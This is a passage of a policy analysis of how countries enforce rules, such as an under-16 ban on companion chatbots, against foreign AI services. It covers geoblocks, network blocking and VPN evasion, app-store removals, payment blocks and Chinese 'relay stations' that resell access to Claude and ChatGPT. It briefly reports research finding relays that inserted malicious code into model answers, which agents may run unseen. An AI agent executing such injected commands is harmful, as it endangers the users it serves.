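Since 9 March 2026, Australian codes have required companion chatbots to keep sexually explicit and other age-restricted material from under-18s, either by not generating it or by checking users' ages. Industry drafted the codes and the regulator registered them, according to eSafety's *Age restricted Material Codes fact sheet* (2026). A company that breaches a direction to comply risks a penalty of up to A$49.5 million (about US$35 million).

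eSafety had sent legal notices to four companion services in October 2025, asking how they protected children. None had meaningful age checks at the time. By March 2026 they had responded in different ways:

| Service | Response |
|---|---|
| Character.AI | Introduced age checks for Australians and removed chat for under-18s |
| Chub AI | Geoblocked Australia |
| Chai | Ended free chats with companions and required a subscription |
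| Nomi | Promised further age checks |

The regulator counted both the improved age checks and Chub AI's departure as positive. Chub AI had no staff for safety or moderation, so compliance would probably have been expensive. A geoblock costs very little, and in the earlier model it may be slightly better for the provider than leaving, because the provider keeps whatever it earns from users who get past the block. Nobody has published figures on how many Australians still use Chub AI.

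Four services are a small sample, and a regulator had already questioned each of them. eSafety has said it could act against "gatekeeper" companies, such as app stores and search engines, when services ignore the codes, according to The Star's *Australia says it may go after app stores, search engines* (2026).

### The suicide forum

Ofcom's first investigation under the Online Safety Act concerned an American forum, which Ofcom does not name, that hosts instructions for suicide. Campaigners link the forum to more than 130 deaths in Britain. The case shows that a regulator may have to do a lot of work to make a geoblock effective.

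Ofcom opened the investigation in April 2025, and the forum blocked British IP addresses on 1 July. In November the charity Samaritans gave Ofcom evidence that people in Britain could still reach the site (Ofcom, 2025). In May 2026 the regulator fined the provider £950,000 and said it was preparing to ask a court to have the site blocked. The forum then closed a gap that had let registered British users log in without a VPN.

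On 20 July, Ofcom reported in *Online suicide forum investigation and review of enforcement powers* (2026) that the block now kept out the vast majority of British users who did not use a VPN. A very small number of registered users could still get in for technical reasons. Ofcom had found no further change that would shut out more people in Britain without affecting users elsewhere, and the Act does not let it regulate a site's worldwide use. Campaigners condemned the outcome, according to Figueiredo's *UK watchdog's online suicide forum enforcement hits jurisdictional limits* (2026).

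Since the forum is no longer in breach, Ofcom cannot seek a court block, even though the fine is unpaid. But the forum can lift its geoblock at any time. Ofcom considered asking for an order that would take effect automatically if that happened, but the Act does not provide for one, so Ofcom staff have to keep checking whether the site still blocks visitors from Britain.

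## Blocking by internet providers

A state that does not want to rely on a foreign site's own geoblock can order network blocking, which requires internet providers on its territory to stop their customers from reaching the site. This needs no help from the host state, because the providers are local companies that could lose customers and licences if they refused. Even Byrne, 4chan's lawyer, accepts that Britain has a sovereign right to block 4chan.

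### How a block works

Suppose the 15-year-old in country B opens the companion's app. The phone asks a resolver, a kind of directory server normally run by the user's internet provider, for the numerical IP address behind the service's domain name. It then sends data to that address through the provider's routers, and the app and the companion's server set up an encrypted connection. The provider can interfere at any of these steps.

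| Method | What the internet provider does | What gets past | What it blocks by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| By domain name | Its resolver gives no address, or the address of a warning page | Users who switch resolver; new domain names | Everything else under the same name |
| By internet address | Its routers drop data sent to the address | Services that move to a new address | Other services at the same address |
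| By inspection | Its equipment reads the start of each connection and cuts off the listed services | VPNs; connections that hide the service's name | Lawful traffic that looks like the target |

Domain blocking is cheap because internet providers already run the resolvers that look up domain names. But users can choose another company's resolver in their phone's settings, and some browsers send encrypted lookups to one by default. The agent's provider can also register a new domain name for a few dollars. And since a block covers the whole domain, a state can't use it to remove one agent from a website that offers hundreds.

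Blocking an IP address still works if the user changes DNS resolver. However, hosting companies often put thousands of unrelated sites behind one address, and a blocked service can move to a new address within minutes.

Inspection is the most precise method, but it needs expensive equipment throughout the network. Encryption hides the pages a user opens and anything the user types, but the opening message of a connection normally still shows the site's name, because a server that hosts many sites needs it to select the right one. A newer standard, Encrypted Client Hello, hides that name too, leaving only the hosting company's name visible. The state must then either allow all such connections or block them all. Russia began blocking them in 2024.

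A VPN defeats all three methods, since the internet provider sees only an encrypted connection to the VPN's server. To stop that, the state has to find and block the VPNs as well.

### Italy's Piracy Shield

Since February 2024, owners of football broadcasting rights in Italy have been able to enter domain names and IP addresses into Piracy Shield, a platform belonging to the communications regulator, AGCOM. Internet providers must block each entry within 30 minutes, and no judge reviews it beforehand.

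Within weeks the list included an address of Cloudflare, an American company that delivers web pages for millions of sites, and unrelated sites went offline. On 19 October 2024 somebody listed a domain name that Google Drive uses for downloads, and many Italians could not access their files for several hours. Researchers at the University of Twente later found that the blocks had affected hundreds of legitimate websites.

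Cloudflare refused to apply the list to its public resolver, which Italians can use to get around domain blocks. In January 2026 AGCOM announced a fine of about €14 million, or 1% of the company's worldwide turnover. Cloudflare's chief executive threatened to remove its servers from Italian cities, and the company appealed. In Spain, blocks against football piracy have also hit Cloudflare's customers. A Barcelona court refused in March 2025 to annul the order authorizing the blocks, finding that the objectors had not proved any damage.

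Speed causes much of this trouble. An illegal stream of a football match is worth little once the match ends, so rights owners want blocks within minutes, which leaves no time to check who else uses an address. A regulator blocking a companion agent could take the time to check, because the agent will still be online next week.

### What users do when a site disappears

The best evidence comes from Britain, where copyright owners have obtained court-ordered blocks on piracy sites since 2011. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) compares three rounds of blocking. In 2012, six internet providers with 98% of the market blocked The Pirate Bay, then the country's most popular piracy site. Courts ordered blocks on 19 more sites in 2013 and another 53 in 2014. The blocks applied to everyone, which left no unaffected group for comparison,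 so the researchers tested whether heavy users of the blocked sites changed their habits more than people who had used them little or never.

After the Pirate Bay block, legal viewing did not rise, and users went to other piracy sites and visited VPN sites more often. After each of the two larger rounds, piracy fell and affected users used paid streaming services 7% to 12% more. *Website Blocking Revisited* (2016), an earlier paper on the 2014 round, found that visits to the blocked sites fell by about 90%, so most of their users seem not to have used a VPN to reach them.

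Danaher and colleagues explain the difference by the effort of switching. A pirate who loses one site probably knows another. If dozens vanish together, the pirate has to find a new site, learn how it works and trust it not to carry malware, and a subscription starts to look easier. Poort and colleagues (2014) had also found that blocking only The Pirate Bay, elsewhere in Europe, did not reduce total piracy. Poort's study matters because the film industry helps to fund the research centre with which some of Danaher's team work. In TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*, Danaher responds that the centre guarantees the right to publish even if the studios dislike the results.

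Country B should therefore expect little from blocking one companion agent while dozens of others remain available. Even blocking all of them might work less well than the piracy blocks did, because a 15-year-old whom the law bars from every companion has no legal alternative to buy. Companions are also harder to replace than films. The same film is on many sites, but only one provider has the character that remembers a user's past conversations, so the user has more reason to get around the block with a VPN.

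Recent figures on VPN use mostly concern age checks, which people also use VPNs to evade. Britain's age-check rules for pornography took effect on 25 July 2025. Ofcom estimated that daily users of VPN apps rose from about 650,000 before that date to more than 1.4 million in mid-August, then fell to about 900,000 by November, reversing about two-thirds of the increase. Some people presumably gave up, and others may have found sites that didn't check.

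American evidence supports the second explanation. David Lang and colleagues (2025) studied searches in states that had passed age-check laws. Pornhub, the largest site, often blocked all users in those states. Searches for Pornhub fell by 51%, while searches for its largest noncompliant rival rose by 48% and searches for VPNs rose by 24%.

### Britain's business disruption measures

Ofcom cannot order a block itself. It has to ask a court, using powers that the Online Safety Act calls business disruption measures. Under section 144 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, a court can make companies such as payment firms, advertising networks and search engines withdraw their services from a site. Section 146 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* provides for access restriction orders, which make internet providers or app stores impede British users' access. To get an access restriction order, Ofcom normally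 has to show that:

- the site's provider has breached a duty and is still in breach
- the provider has ignored the steps Ofcom required or would be likely to, or the risk of harm is too serious to wait (an unpaid fine for the breach can also count, if Ofcom's decision required no steps)
- withdrawing payments, advertising and search results has not prevented significant harm to people in the UK, or would be unlikely to
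- the block is appropriate and proportionate to the risk

The court must consider the rights of the site, the internet providers and British users, and give the order an end date. As far as possible, the block must not affect other internet services, so blocking an address they share with the site would be hard to justify. The court can make the order without warning the site, and Ofcom can apply for an interim order before it finishes its investigation.

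The words "still in breach" explain why the suicide forum escaped a block, since Ofcom accepts an effective geoblock as compliance.

No court had granted any of these orders by October 2026, as far as Ofcom's public statements show. Ofcom had threatened 4chan with them, according to Linklaters' *The UK's Online Safety Act heats up* (2026). It had also begun preparing an application against the suicide forum, but the geoblock removed the grounds for one. In January it said that it could seek a block on X over Grok but would have to clear a high bar, as Figueiredo (2026) reported in *Grok ban remains on table, but UK regulator warns of 'high bar'*.

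Some steps to limit access are voluntary and do not need a court order. Major search engines removed their links to the forum after Ofcom's investigation. In July Ofcom wrote to internet providers to confirm that its net neutrality guidance, which limits how they may treat different kinds of traffic, does not prevent them from adding suicide material to their content filters.

#### The changes Ofcom wants

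Griffiths set out Ofcom's ideas for stronger powers in the letter of 6 October to the House of Lords committee. Parliament could:

- drop the requirement of a continuing breach, so that a court could make a pre-emptive order against a site that has geoblocked Britain or gone offline but could easily return
- allow a block, or the withdrawal of payments and advertising, for an unpaid fine alone
- let Ofcom seek an interim order when it has grounds to suspect a breach and the matter is urgent, since at present it needs almost as much evidence as for a full order
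- say expressly that an order can expand to cover new sites with the same content or branding, such as mirror sites, without another hearing

The forum's case supports the change on mirror sites. In November 2025 Ofcom learned that people in Britain could reach the forum through a mirror site despite its geoblock, according to MLex's *Platforms must actively maintain geoblocks to comply with law, UK regulator says* (2025). English courts have for years granted copyright owners blocking orders that also cover a site's new addresses.

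A pre-emptive order would barely affect ordinary users, because they already can't open the site. It also wouldn't keep out many more people. If the order covered internet providers with 98% of the market, it would stop 882,000 of the million would-be users in the earlier example, the same number as the geoblock. Its advantage is that the site's owners could no longer let British users back in.

Blocking for unpaid fines is harder to defend. Two of the nine providers that owe Ofcom money have added age checks, so blocking them would cut adults off from sites that now obey the law. Blocking might not bring in the money either, since a provider that owes several years of local earnings may prefer to leave the market.

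#### Critics on both sides

Byrne calls the interim powers a way to censor foreign websites before any enforcement process. He says Parliament rejected them when it passed the Act, and that users could easily get around them with a VPN. He says a block on 4chan would amount to Britain "censoring its own people and ISPs"; 4chan has already accepted that outcome.

The columnist Adele Walton attacks Ofcom for doing too little, objecting that it trusts the forum's founders to run a voluntary geoblock, which bereaved parents got around with a VPN. Sir Jeremy Wright, who was the responsible minister when the government published its first plans for the law, said on 3 November that the Act allows more than Ofcom is prepared to do, though he was not speaking of blocking in particular. The Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026) records his evidence.

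Byrne and Walton both point to VPNs, but people could use them to get around a court-ordered block just as they get around the geoblock. Walton has a stronger argument about who should control access to a site that has repeatedly posted methods of suicide. Byrne's argument about VPNs matters less for a business that wants British customers. In the earlier model, a block changes the provider's best choice once it cuts local earnings by more than a fifth, and a block that stops 88% of users cuts them by far more. 4chan is different because it seems willing to lose its British audience altogether.

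### China and Russia

China filters traffic where its network meets the rest of the world, using all three methods. The system returns false addresses for banned domain names, drops data sent to banned addresses, and cuts connections whose opening message contains a banned name. It also looks for VPNs and similar tools. Mingshi Wu and colleagues (2023) showed that from late 2021 the system blocked some connections because their first message looked like random data, as fully encrypted traffic does. They estimated that this rule would wrongly block about 0.6% of ordinary traffic if China applied it everywhere. The censors reduced wrongful blocking by applying the rule only to certain foreign data centres, and to about a quarter of connections there.

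Mistakes in blocking at that scale can cause widespread outages. On 20 August 2025, the system cut standard encrypted web connections between China and the rest of the world for 74 minutes.

Even China's filters can be bypassed, as the Chinese scientists who used ChatGPT show, but they may not need to stop everyone. In an experiment published in 2019, Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave students in Beijing a free tool for getting past the filters. Access alone did not lead the students to seek out politically sensitive news, and domestic services met most of their needs.

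Russia started with cruder methods. In April 2018 its regulator, Roskomnadzor, tried to block the messaging app Telegram, which moved between IP addresses at Amazon and Google. Roskomnadzor blocked nearly 20 million addresses, and shops and online games stopped working as a result. Telegram mostly stayed available, and Russia gave up in 2020. A 2019 law required internet providers to install traffic-inspection equipment that Roskomnadzor controls remotely. In March 2021 Roskomnadzor used it to slow Twitter by targeting "t.co", Twitter's link-shortening domain. This also slowed any site whose domain name contained those letters, including microsoft.com and reddit.com.

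The equipment has since allowed Russia to do much more. It slowed YouTube until many people could not use it, and Roskomnadzor said it had blocked 258 VPN services by October 2025. From June 2025, Russian users of many sites behind Cloudflare received only the first 16 kilobytes of a page, too little for most pages to load. In February 2026 Russia blocked WhatsApp while promoting Max, a state-backed messenger. Citing drone attacks, regional authorities have repeatedly cut off mobile internet, which also stops card payments and taxi apps.

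A democracy could buy similar equipment, but using it against VPNs would interfere with tools that companies use for remote work and journalists use to protect sources. That seems disproportionate if the aim is to keep teenagers away from a companion agent, and a later government would inherit the equipment.

### What a block does to an agent

If the companion has its own app and website, country B can block its domain name, and most users will lose it. Many agents are harder to isolate. The companion might also work as a contact inside a foreign messaging app, for example. The 15-year-old's phone would then connect only to the messaging company, which passes the messages to the companion's server abroad. The internet provider in country B would see ordinary messaging traffic and would have to block the whole messenger to stop it. If a third of the million would-be users reach the companion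 this way, blocking the domain stops 588,000 people instead of 882,000.

The same thing happens when a general-purpose assistant offers other companies' agents inside its own product. An assistant hosted in country A can also open the companion's website for the user, which gets past a network block as well as a geoblock.

Assistants may also weaken network blocks by making it easier to switch sites. Danaher's team attributes the success of the large piracy blocks to the trouble of finding a new site and learning to use it. An agent can search for a working mirror and set up the account in a minute or two. The British results from 2013 and 2014 may therefore overstate how well blocking works on people who have such an assistant, though nobody seems to have measured this yet.

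Blocking does even less to enforce the bank rule, because a block on the provider's domain doesn't affect the connection from the agent's server in country A to the bank in country B. Country B could order internet providers to drop connections from the agent's servers. But those servers are probably rented in a cloud data centre, where addresses pass from one customer to another, so the order might cut off one of the bank's suppliers. The bank can refuse the agent with far less damage.

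A domain block can make matters worse when an agent already has its instructions. Suppose an adult in country B has given an agent hosted in country A the login to a bank account and told it to pay the rent and move spare cash into savings every month. Country B then blocks the provider's domain. The agent keeps logging in to the bank from country A, but its owner can no longer open the app to check on it or tell it to stop. Unless the owner has a VPN, they have to change the bank password or ask the bank to cancel the agent's access. A regulator that plans to block an agent with access to people's accounts should warn its users before the block starts.

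## App stores, payment firms, resellers and business users

A network block does not affect the companion's business partners. Its provider in country A still needs an app store to get the program onto phones and a card company to collect subscriptions. Lawyers call such companies intermediaries. The big ones have offices, bank accounts and millions of customers in country B, so country B can order them to drop the companion without country A's help. It can give similar orders to local resellers and to businesses that use foreign agents in their own work.

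Intermediaries usually obey, because one foreign service earns them little. If people in country B spend 1 million a year on the companion through a store that charges 15% commission, the store earns 150,000, and it would risk far more by defying the government. For the same reason, a store has little motive to defend a lawful app against a mistaken order.

| Target | What the state demands | Who carries it out | Speed | What gets past |
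|---|---|---|---|---|
| App store | Remove the app in one country | Usually Apple or Google | Hours, once the store agrees | Installed copies, websites, disguised apps |
| Payment firm | Refuse payments to certain merchants | Banks and card networks | Years to set up, then about a second per payment | Free services, cryptocurrency, false merchant codes |
| Reseller | Stop selling access | The reseller, or the police | Weeks or months per case | New resellers with new domain names |
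| Business user | Use only agents that meet the rules | The firm's own staff | Months, often with a transition period | Private users |

### App stores

A store can withdraw an app in one country and keep offering it elsewhere. It can also act quickly. One evening in August 2026, Apple removed the messenger Telegram for 40 minutes over child sexual abuse material, according to Mel's *Telegram kurzzeitig aus dem App Store verbannt* (2026).

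The closest real case to country B's companion is Talkie, an app for chatting with AI characters. Apple removed it worldwide in November 2026 after ABC News and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported on its characters and children (Seyfferth 2026, *Apple entfernt den KI-Chatbot Talkie weltweit aus dem App Store*). This went much further than an under-16 rule in one country would require, since adults everywhere lost the app too.

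A state can require app stores by law to remove an app, rather than depend on their judgement. A 2024 American law set a penalty of $5,000 per user for app stores that kept distributing TikTok while its Chinese parent still owned it. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so the theoretical maximum was $850 billion. Apple and Google removed TikTok on 18 January 2025 and restored it on 13 February, after the attorney general assured them that they would not face penalties. Americans who already had the app kept using it throughout, apart from a shutdown of less than a day that TikTok imposed itself.

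Suppose half of the million people in country B who want the companion already have it on their phones. Removing it from the stores does not affect those 500,000. If three in ten of the others use the companion's website instead, the removal stops 350,000 people, compared with 882,000 for the network block in the earlier example. The 350,000 should grow as people replace their phones and old versions stop working.

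Users can also install apps from outside the official store on most Android phones. When Apple removed the Russian social network VK and the state-backed messenger Max in June 2026, new installations on iPhones stopped, and the Russian government suggested using Android, according to WinFuture's *Apple sperrt russische Apps* (2026). Developers can also bring a banned app back under another name. American sanctions bar certain Russian banks' apps from the US store, but in late 2025 researchers found 52 apps there that sanctions should have kept out. Two more banking apps got in later, one disguised as a timer for work breaks, as MacTechNews' *iOS App Store* reports.

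China relies more on app stores to check apps before they go on sale. In August 2023, Apple removed some chatbot apps from its Chinese store because they lacked a licence. During a 2026 campaign against AI misuse, the stores run by Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo vetted developers more strictly and rechecked apps they already listed, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026).

### DeepSeek

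DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released a chatbot app in January 2025 that topped download charts in several countries within days. On 28 January the Garante, Italy's privacy regulator, asked the two companies behind the service how they handled personal data. They replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that they had removed the app from Italian stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to them.

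On 30 January, the Garante's staff found that the app had gone from Apple's and Google's stores and that the QR code on DeepSeek's website no longer led to it. But the website still worked for people who had already registered, so the regulator held that DeepSeek was plainly offering its service to people in Italy and that the GDPR applied. It also found that DeepSeek had no EU representative and stored users' data in China without the required safeguards. Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) ordered the companies to stop processing the data of people in Italy at once.

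The Garante's order binds the two Chinese companies but not Apple, Google or Italian internet providers. In April 2025 Guido Scorza, one of the Garante's commissioners, said the regulator could do little once DeepSeek had denied that the GDPR applied, according to IAPP, the association of privacy professionals.

Italy's competition authority got further with DeepSeek than the Garante did. It opened a case in June 2025 because DeepSeek did not warn users clearly enough that the chatbot can make things up, and closed it some months later when the company promised better warnings. Better warnings were a small concession, whereas accepting the Garante's order would have meant accepting the GDPR across the whole EU, including its limits on sending data to China. That may be why DeepSeek answered the competition authority and dismissed the Garante.

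#### South Korea and Germany

In South Korea, DeepSeek cooperated with the privacy regulator. It named a local agent, admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law, and suspended new downloads on 15 February 2025 on the regulator's advice. Existing users could keep using the app, and the website stayed open. The regulator found that DeepSeek had sent prompts to a ByteDance affiliate without users' consent. DeepSeek stopped the transfers, published a revised privacy policy in Korean, and put the app back in the stores on 28 April.

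In May 2025 Berlin's data-protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to bring its data transfers to China into line with the GDPR or withdraw its app from German stores, and the company did neither. On 27 June Kamp reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act. A store must examine such a report promptly and decide whether to remove the app, but the report does not order it to do so. The store may lose its protection from liability if it keeps hosting something it knows to be illegal. The app was still in both companies' German stores months later, and neither company appears to have announced a decision.

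In Italy and South Korea, DeepSeek took the app down itself. Germany is the only one of the three where a regulator asked the app stores to act against the company's wishes, and the request had no visible effect. The case therefore offers little evidence of what a binding order to Apple or Google would achieve.

#### Government devices

Governments have found it much easier to control their own devices. Taiwan, Australia and several South Korean ministries barred DeepSeek from official devices within about two weeks of its rise, and some American states and agencies did the same.

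The widest ban came from the US Department of Homeland Security, whose order of July 2026 appeared in the Federal Register on 20 October. Civilian agencies may not buy DeepSeek's products and must remove those they already have, although they can ask for exemptions or more time. The order does not cover the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. It does cover third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", a phrase it does not define. According to *USA verbannen DeepSeek aus allen Bundesbehörden* (Cornelißen, 2026), the security specialist Katie Moussouris pointed out that this could include any software whose programmers once used DeepSeek to write or test code, and that suppliers could not rule out such use or agencies check for it. The order also makes no exception for DeepSeek's downloadable models when they run on American servers.

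| Place | Main step | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | Order to stop processing Italians' data, January 2025 | The order has no end date |
| South Korea | Suspension of new downloads, February 2025 | Downloads resumed in April 2025, under a new privacy policy |
| Germany | Report to Apple and Google, June 2025 | No announced removal |
| United States | Removal from federal civilian agencies | Purchasing ban took effect at once, removal under way since October 2026 |

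### Payment blocking and online gambling

The best-documented attempt to cut off foreign services through payments is the American Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act of 2006. In the early 2000s Americans were betting billions of dollars a year on websites in places such as Antigua and Gibraltar, where American police had no power. The Act made it a crime for a gambling business to knowingly accept most kinds of payment for bets that other laws already prohibited. It also required the Treasury and the Federal Reserve to write rules for banks, card networks and other payment companies, which had to comply from June 2010.

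A card payment goes through these steps:

1. The gambling site opens an account with a bank that processes its card payments. That bank gives the site a four-digit code for its type of business, 7995 for betting.
2. A customer types in a card number. The request that reaches the customer's own bank carries the code and a sign that the purchase is online.
3. The customer's bank refuses the payment automatically.

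The block works only if the first bank, which is often foreign, uses the right code. Cheques and ordinary transfers carry no such code, so the rules for them mainly require banks to vet their business customers.

The law had its biggest early effect long before banks had to follow the rules. Shares in PartyGaming, a London-listed company that ran the leading poker site, lost more than half their value in one day after Congress passed the bill, and the company stopped taking American bets once the president signed it. In January 2007 American authorities arrested two founders of Neteller, an Isle of Man payment firm that many gamblers used, while the founders were in the United States. Neteller left the American market too.

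Two privately owned rivals, PokerStars and Full Tilt, stayed and took over much of the business. According to federal prosecutors in New York, their payment processors invented online shops that supposedly sold golf balls and jewellery, and they invested in struggling small banks that agreed to handle the money. In April 2011 the prosecutors charged 11 people and seized the sites' domain names. PokerStars later settled for $731 million. It took a criminal case to remove the companies willing to lie to banks, which the payment rules alone had not done.

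#### Antigua's case

Antigua and Barbuda, which licensed many of the gambling sites, had complained to the World Trade Organization in 2003 about older American gambling laws. In 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body held that the United States had promised to let foreign companies supply gambling services across the border, and had broken that promise with a complete ban. It accepted that the laws served to protect public morals, which can justify an exception. But it found that the United States had not shown that it applied them evenly, since another federal law seemed to let American companies take remote bets on horse races.

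The United States withdrew its promise instead of changing its laws to comply. Antigua asked to retaliate by $3.4 billion a year. In December 2007 arbitrators allowed $21 million, which Antigua could take by suspending its protection of American copyrights and other intellectual property. It appears never to have done so.

Country B would have a good public-morals argument for its under-16 rule if it held domestic companions to the same standard. Stopping payments to foreign companies while local ones served children would repeat the American mistake. The practical risk has fallen because the Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019. A large host state could still retaliate with tariffs, which Antigua was too small to do effectively.

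### Could card networks refuse an agent?

Card networks could refuse payments to an unapproved agent's provider if they knew which merchants to refuse. No merchant code exists for companion agents, and their subscriptions look like any other software purchase. Country B would have to give banks a list of names, or persuade the networks to create a code and foreign banks to use it honestly. When a user subscribes through an iPhone app, Apple usually collects the money, so the bank sees only a payment to Apple, and country B would have to enforce its rules through the app store instead.

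An AI companion funded by subscriptions could easily lose more than a fifth of its local earnings to a payment block, enough to make compliance the better choice in the earlier model. One funded by advertising or investors would lose much less. The block also affects adult subscribers, but not a 15-year-old on the free version unless the provider ends free access, as Chai did in Australia.

Payment firms also tend to refuse more than the law requires, because they gain little from any one merchant. In July 2025 the game shop itch.io hid thousands of adult games from its search results, including lawful ones, after campaigners put pressure on payment companies. A regulator that sends banks a vague list should expect lawful services to be blocked too.

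Payments the agent makes are harder to stop. When the companion buys a concert ticket with the user's card, the card is valid and the ticket shop is a lawful merchant, so the bank sees an ordinary purchase. The bank could refuse only if the payment carried a credential identifying the agent. Visa and Mastercard have begun to introduce such credentials.

### Relay services in China

Chinese developers often get past the geoblocks on ChatGPT and Claude through a "relay station". The operator buys or registers accounts in bulk, rents a server abroad, and sells access through it at well below the official price. One operator quoted in China News Weekly's *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (2026) estimates that 2,000 to 5,000 yuan, a few hundred dollars, is enough to start. Customers pay by ordinary Chinese methods, according to the security ministry's notice in *“AI中转站”，风险要防范* (新华网, the Xinhua news agency's website,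 2026). A foreign provider's refusal of Chinese cards therefore doesn't stop them.

In May 2026 a Shanghai operator known online as Guapi announced that he was closing his relay. Police had held him for 37 days, and he expected to be convicted. He said the offence was obtaining access to the models illegally. Shao Shiwei, a criminal lawyer in Shanghai, told China News Weekly that getting around a foreign platform's account checks can count in China as breaking into a computer system. He said an operator with 500,000 yuan in monthly sales and over 10,000 users could face three to seven years in prison. Shao also saw no fully lawful way to resell Claude or GPT in China.

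On 8 June the Ministry of State Security warned the public that some relays leaked or sold users' data. Jiang (2026) reports in *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* that the notice distinguished legitimate operators from unreliable ones. China News Weekly found that wholesalers began to demand an internet business licence from anyone who wanted to resell. A company operating in one province needs registered capital of at least 1 million yuan to get the licence, which rules out most hobbyists.

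The warning had a sound technical basis. Hanzhi Liu and colleagues tested more than 400 relays and found nine that inserted malicious code into the model's answers. This is especially dangerous with agents, which may run a command they receive without showing it to the user.

*AI中转站的生死一梦*, an article on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体, gives a rough industry estimate that 60% to 70% of the relay sites people could find online vanished within three months. Some closed because their operators were frightened, and others because foreign companies had banned their accounts. Many sites last only one to three months and return under a new domain name, so part of the decline may be normal turnover.

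Later evidence suggests that the trade continued. In an eight-day scan, the security company Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relay servers, and it later counted more than 80,000 spread over hundreds of networks (Markovic 2026, *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region*). One operator can run many servers, so these figures don't show how many businesses are involved. But in October resellers were still trading from a Beijing office building, where six of roughly 30 tenants sold access to Claude and other models (The Information, *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*). Cryptocurrency also helps the trade, according to Chainalysis (2026, *How Chinese AI Proxy Services Gain Access to U.S. Models*), which sells tools for tracing it. Large companies have other routes. Ant Group and ByteDance reportedly reached Claude through foreign entities and cloud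 services (Chang 2026, *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*).

China had unusual advantages because the resellers lived within reach of its police and Anthropic was also trying to shut down the same accounts. Country B would have neither advantage against a reseller in a third country, and its companion provider would probably welcome the extra customers.

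### Businesses that use a foreign agent

A state can also regulate the local organisation that uses the agent. In February 2021 Sweden's privacy regulator fined the police 2.5 million kronor (about €250,000) because officers had used Clearview's face-search service without authority. Collecting a fine from a Swedish public body is much easier than collecting one from Clearview, which is based in New York.

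The EU AI Act also gives duties to deployers. Suppose a company in Milan uses an agent hosted in Texas to sort job applications, a high-risk use. The company must follow the provider's instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, tell its workers' representatives before using the agent on staff, and stop using it and notify the authorities if it proves dangerous. Fines for a breach can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The July 2026 amendment postponed most of these duties until December 2027.

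Deployers must keep an AI system's logs for at least six months, but only logs under their own control, and a hosted agent's logs are normally on the provider's server. If the company in Milan wants to know why the agent rejected an applicant, it may need a contract that gives it access to the logs. A large employer can insist on such a clause, but a shop with four employees has to accept the standard terms.

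Financial supervisors have a stronger tool. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, a bank remains fully responsible for what its technology suppliers do, and its contracts for important services must give the bank and its supervisor the right to inspect the supplier. If regulators designate a foreign supplier as critical to the financial system, European banks may use it only if it sets up an EU subsidiary within 12 months. A supplier that wants to keep those customers therefore has to establish the local presence that regulators need. Country B could set the same condition for providers whose agents its banks use, but the banks might then have only the largest providers to choose from.

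Rules of this kind work best on providers that sell to businesses. If companies account for 40% of what a general-purpose assistant earns in country B, a ban on business use costs its provider 0.4 million in the earlier model, twice the loss needed to make compliance the better choice. The companion's provider has almost no business customers, so it would lose almost nothing.

### The private buyer

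The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use an AI system for personal, non-professional purposes, so neither the 15-year-old nor a parent who pays for the subscription has any duties under the Act. The US order on DeepSeek likewise leaves private companies and individuals free to use the service (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026). An employee who pastes company documents into a personal account is somewhere between a private and a business user, because the employer can discipline the employee but can't see the account.

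A state could make private users liable, as Brazil did when it threatened a daily fine for anyone who reached X through a VPN. To enforce the under-16 rule this way, country B would have to investigate children's phones and punish the people the rule is supposed to protect. If it doesn't make users liable, it can act only through local companies that the teenager needs. A teenager who uses the free version of the companion in a browser doesn't need an app store or a bank, which leaves only the phone's maker and the internet provider.

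## Checks by the services that agents enter

The companion's provider can stay out of country B's reach as long as the companion only chats with the 15-year-old. But to send a friend money for a concert ticket, the companion has to enter a bank licensed by country B. Country B can inspect that bank, fine it or close it, so it can also order the bank to check every agent that arrives, wherever the agent runs or its provider is located.

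Country B has the same power over shops, hospitals and its own government portals, but some will be less willing to help than others. A ticket shop wants to sell tickets, so unlike a bank, it may serve an agent whose provider it can't identify. Country B would therefore have to watch shops more closely than banks.

The EU already has a rule much like this. Under its 2015 payments directive, companies that read a customer's account data or start payments for the customer need approval from a national regulator and an office in the EU. Since September 2019 they have also had to identify themselves to the bank with an electronic certificate. The bank must then give them access if the customer agrees. Legislators wrote the rule for budgeting apps, but an agent that does the same job could well fall under it, and its provider couldn't get approval without an office in the EU.

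### How a bank can check an agent

Suppose the companion asks the bank to pay the friend 80. The bank first needs to know whose agent is asking, which it can learn from a signed request. The provider creates two linked keys (very long numbers), keeps one secret and publishes the other on its website. For each request, the agent uses the secret key to compute a signature that covers details such as the bank's domain name and an expiry time. The bank fetches the public key and uses it to check the signature. Nobody can produce a valid signature without the secret key, whereas anyone can copy the user-agent string that the New York crawler bill relies on. The expiry time stops a thief from recording a signed request and reusing it a week later.

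A valid signature proves only that someone with the key sent the request. The company behind the key might be dishonest, or might not exist. Country B therefore needs a register that ties each key to a company with a known address. The register would also give country B a new sanction. The regulator could strike off a provider that ignored its rules, and every bank would then refuse that provider's agents.

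The bank also has to know that its customer sent the agent. The usual method is OAuth, the standard behind many "log in with" buttons. The agent sends the customer to the bank's own page, where the customer logs in and approves the connection. The bank then gives the agent a token, a string of characters that grants limited access to the account. The agent never handles the password, and the bank can cancel the token at any time. If the bank ties the token to the agent's signing key, nobody can use a stolen token without that key. Banks know how old their customers are, so the bank could also refuse to connect a companion agent to a 15-year-old's account. The teenager could still chat with the companion, but it couldn't spend money from the account.

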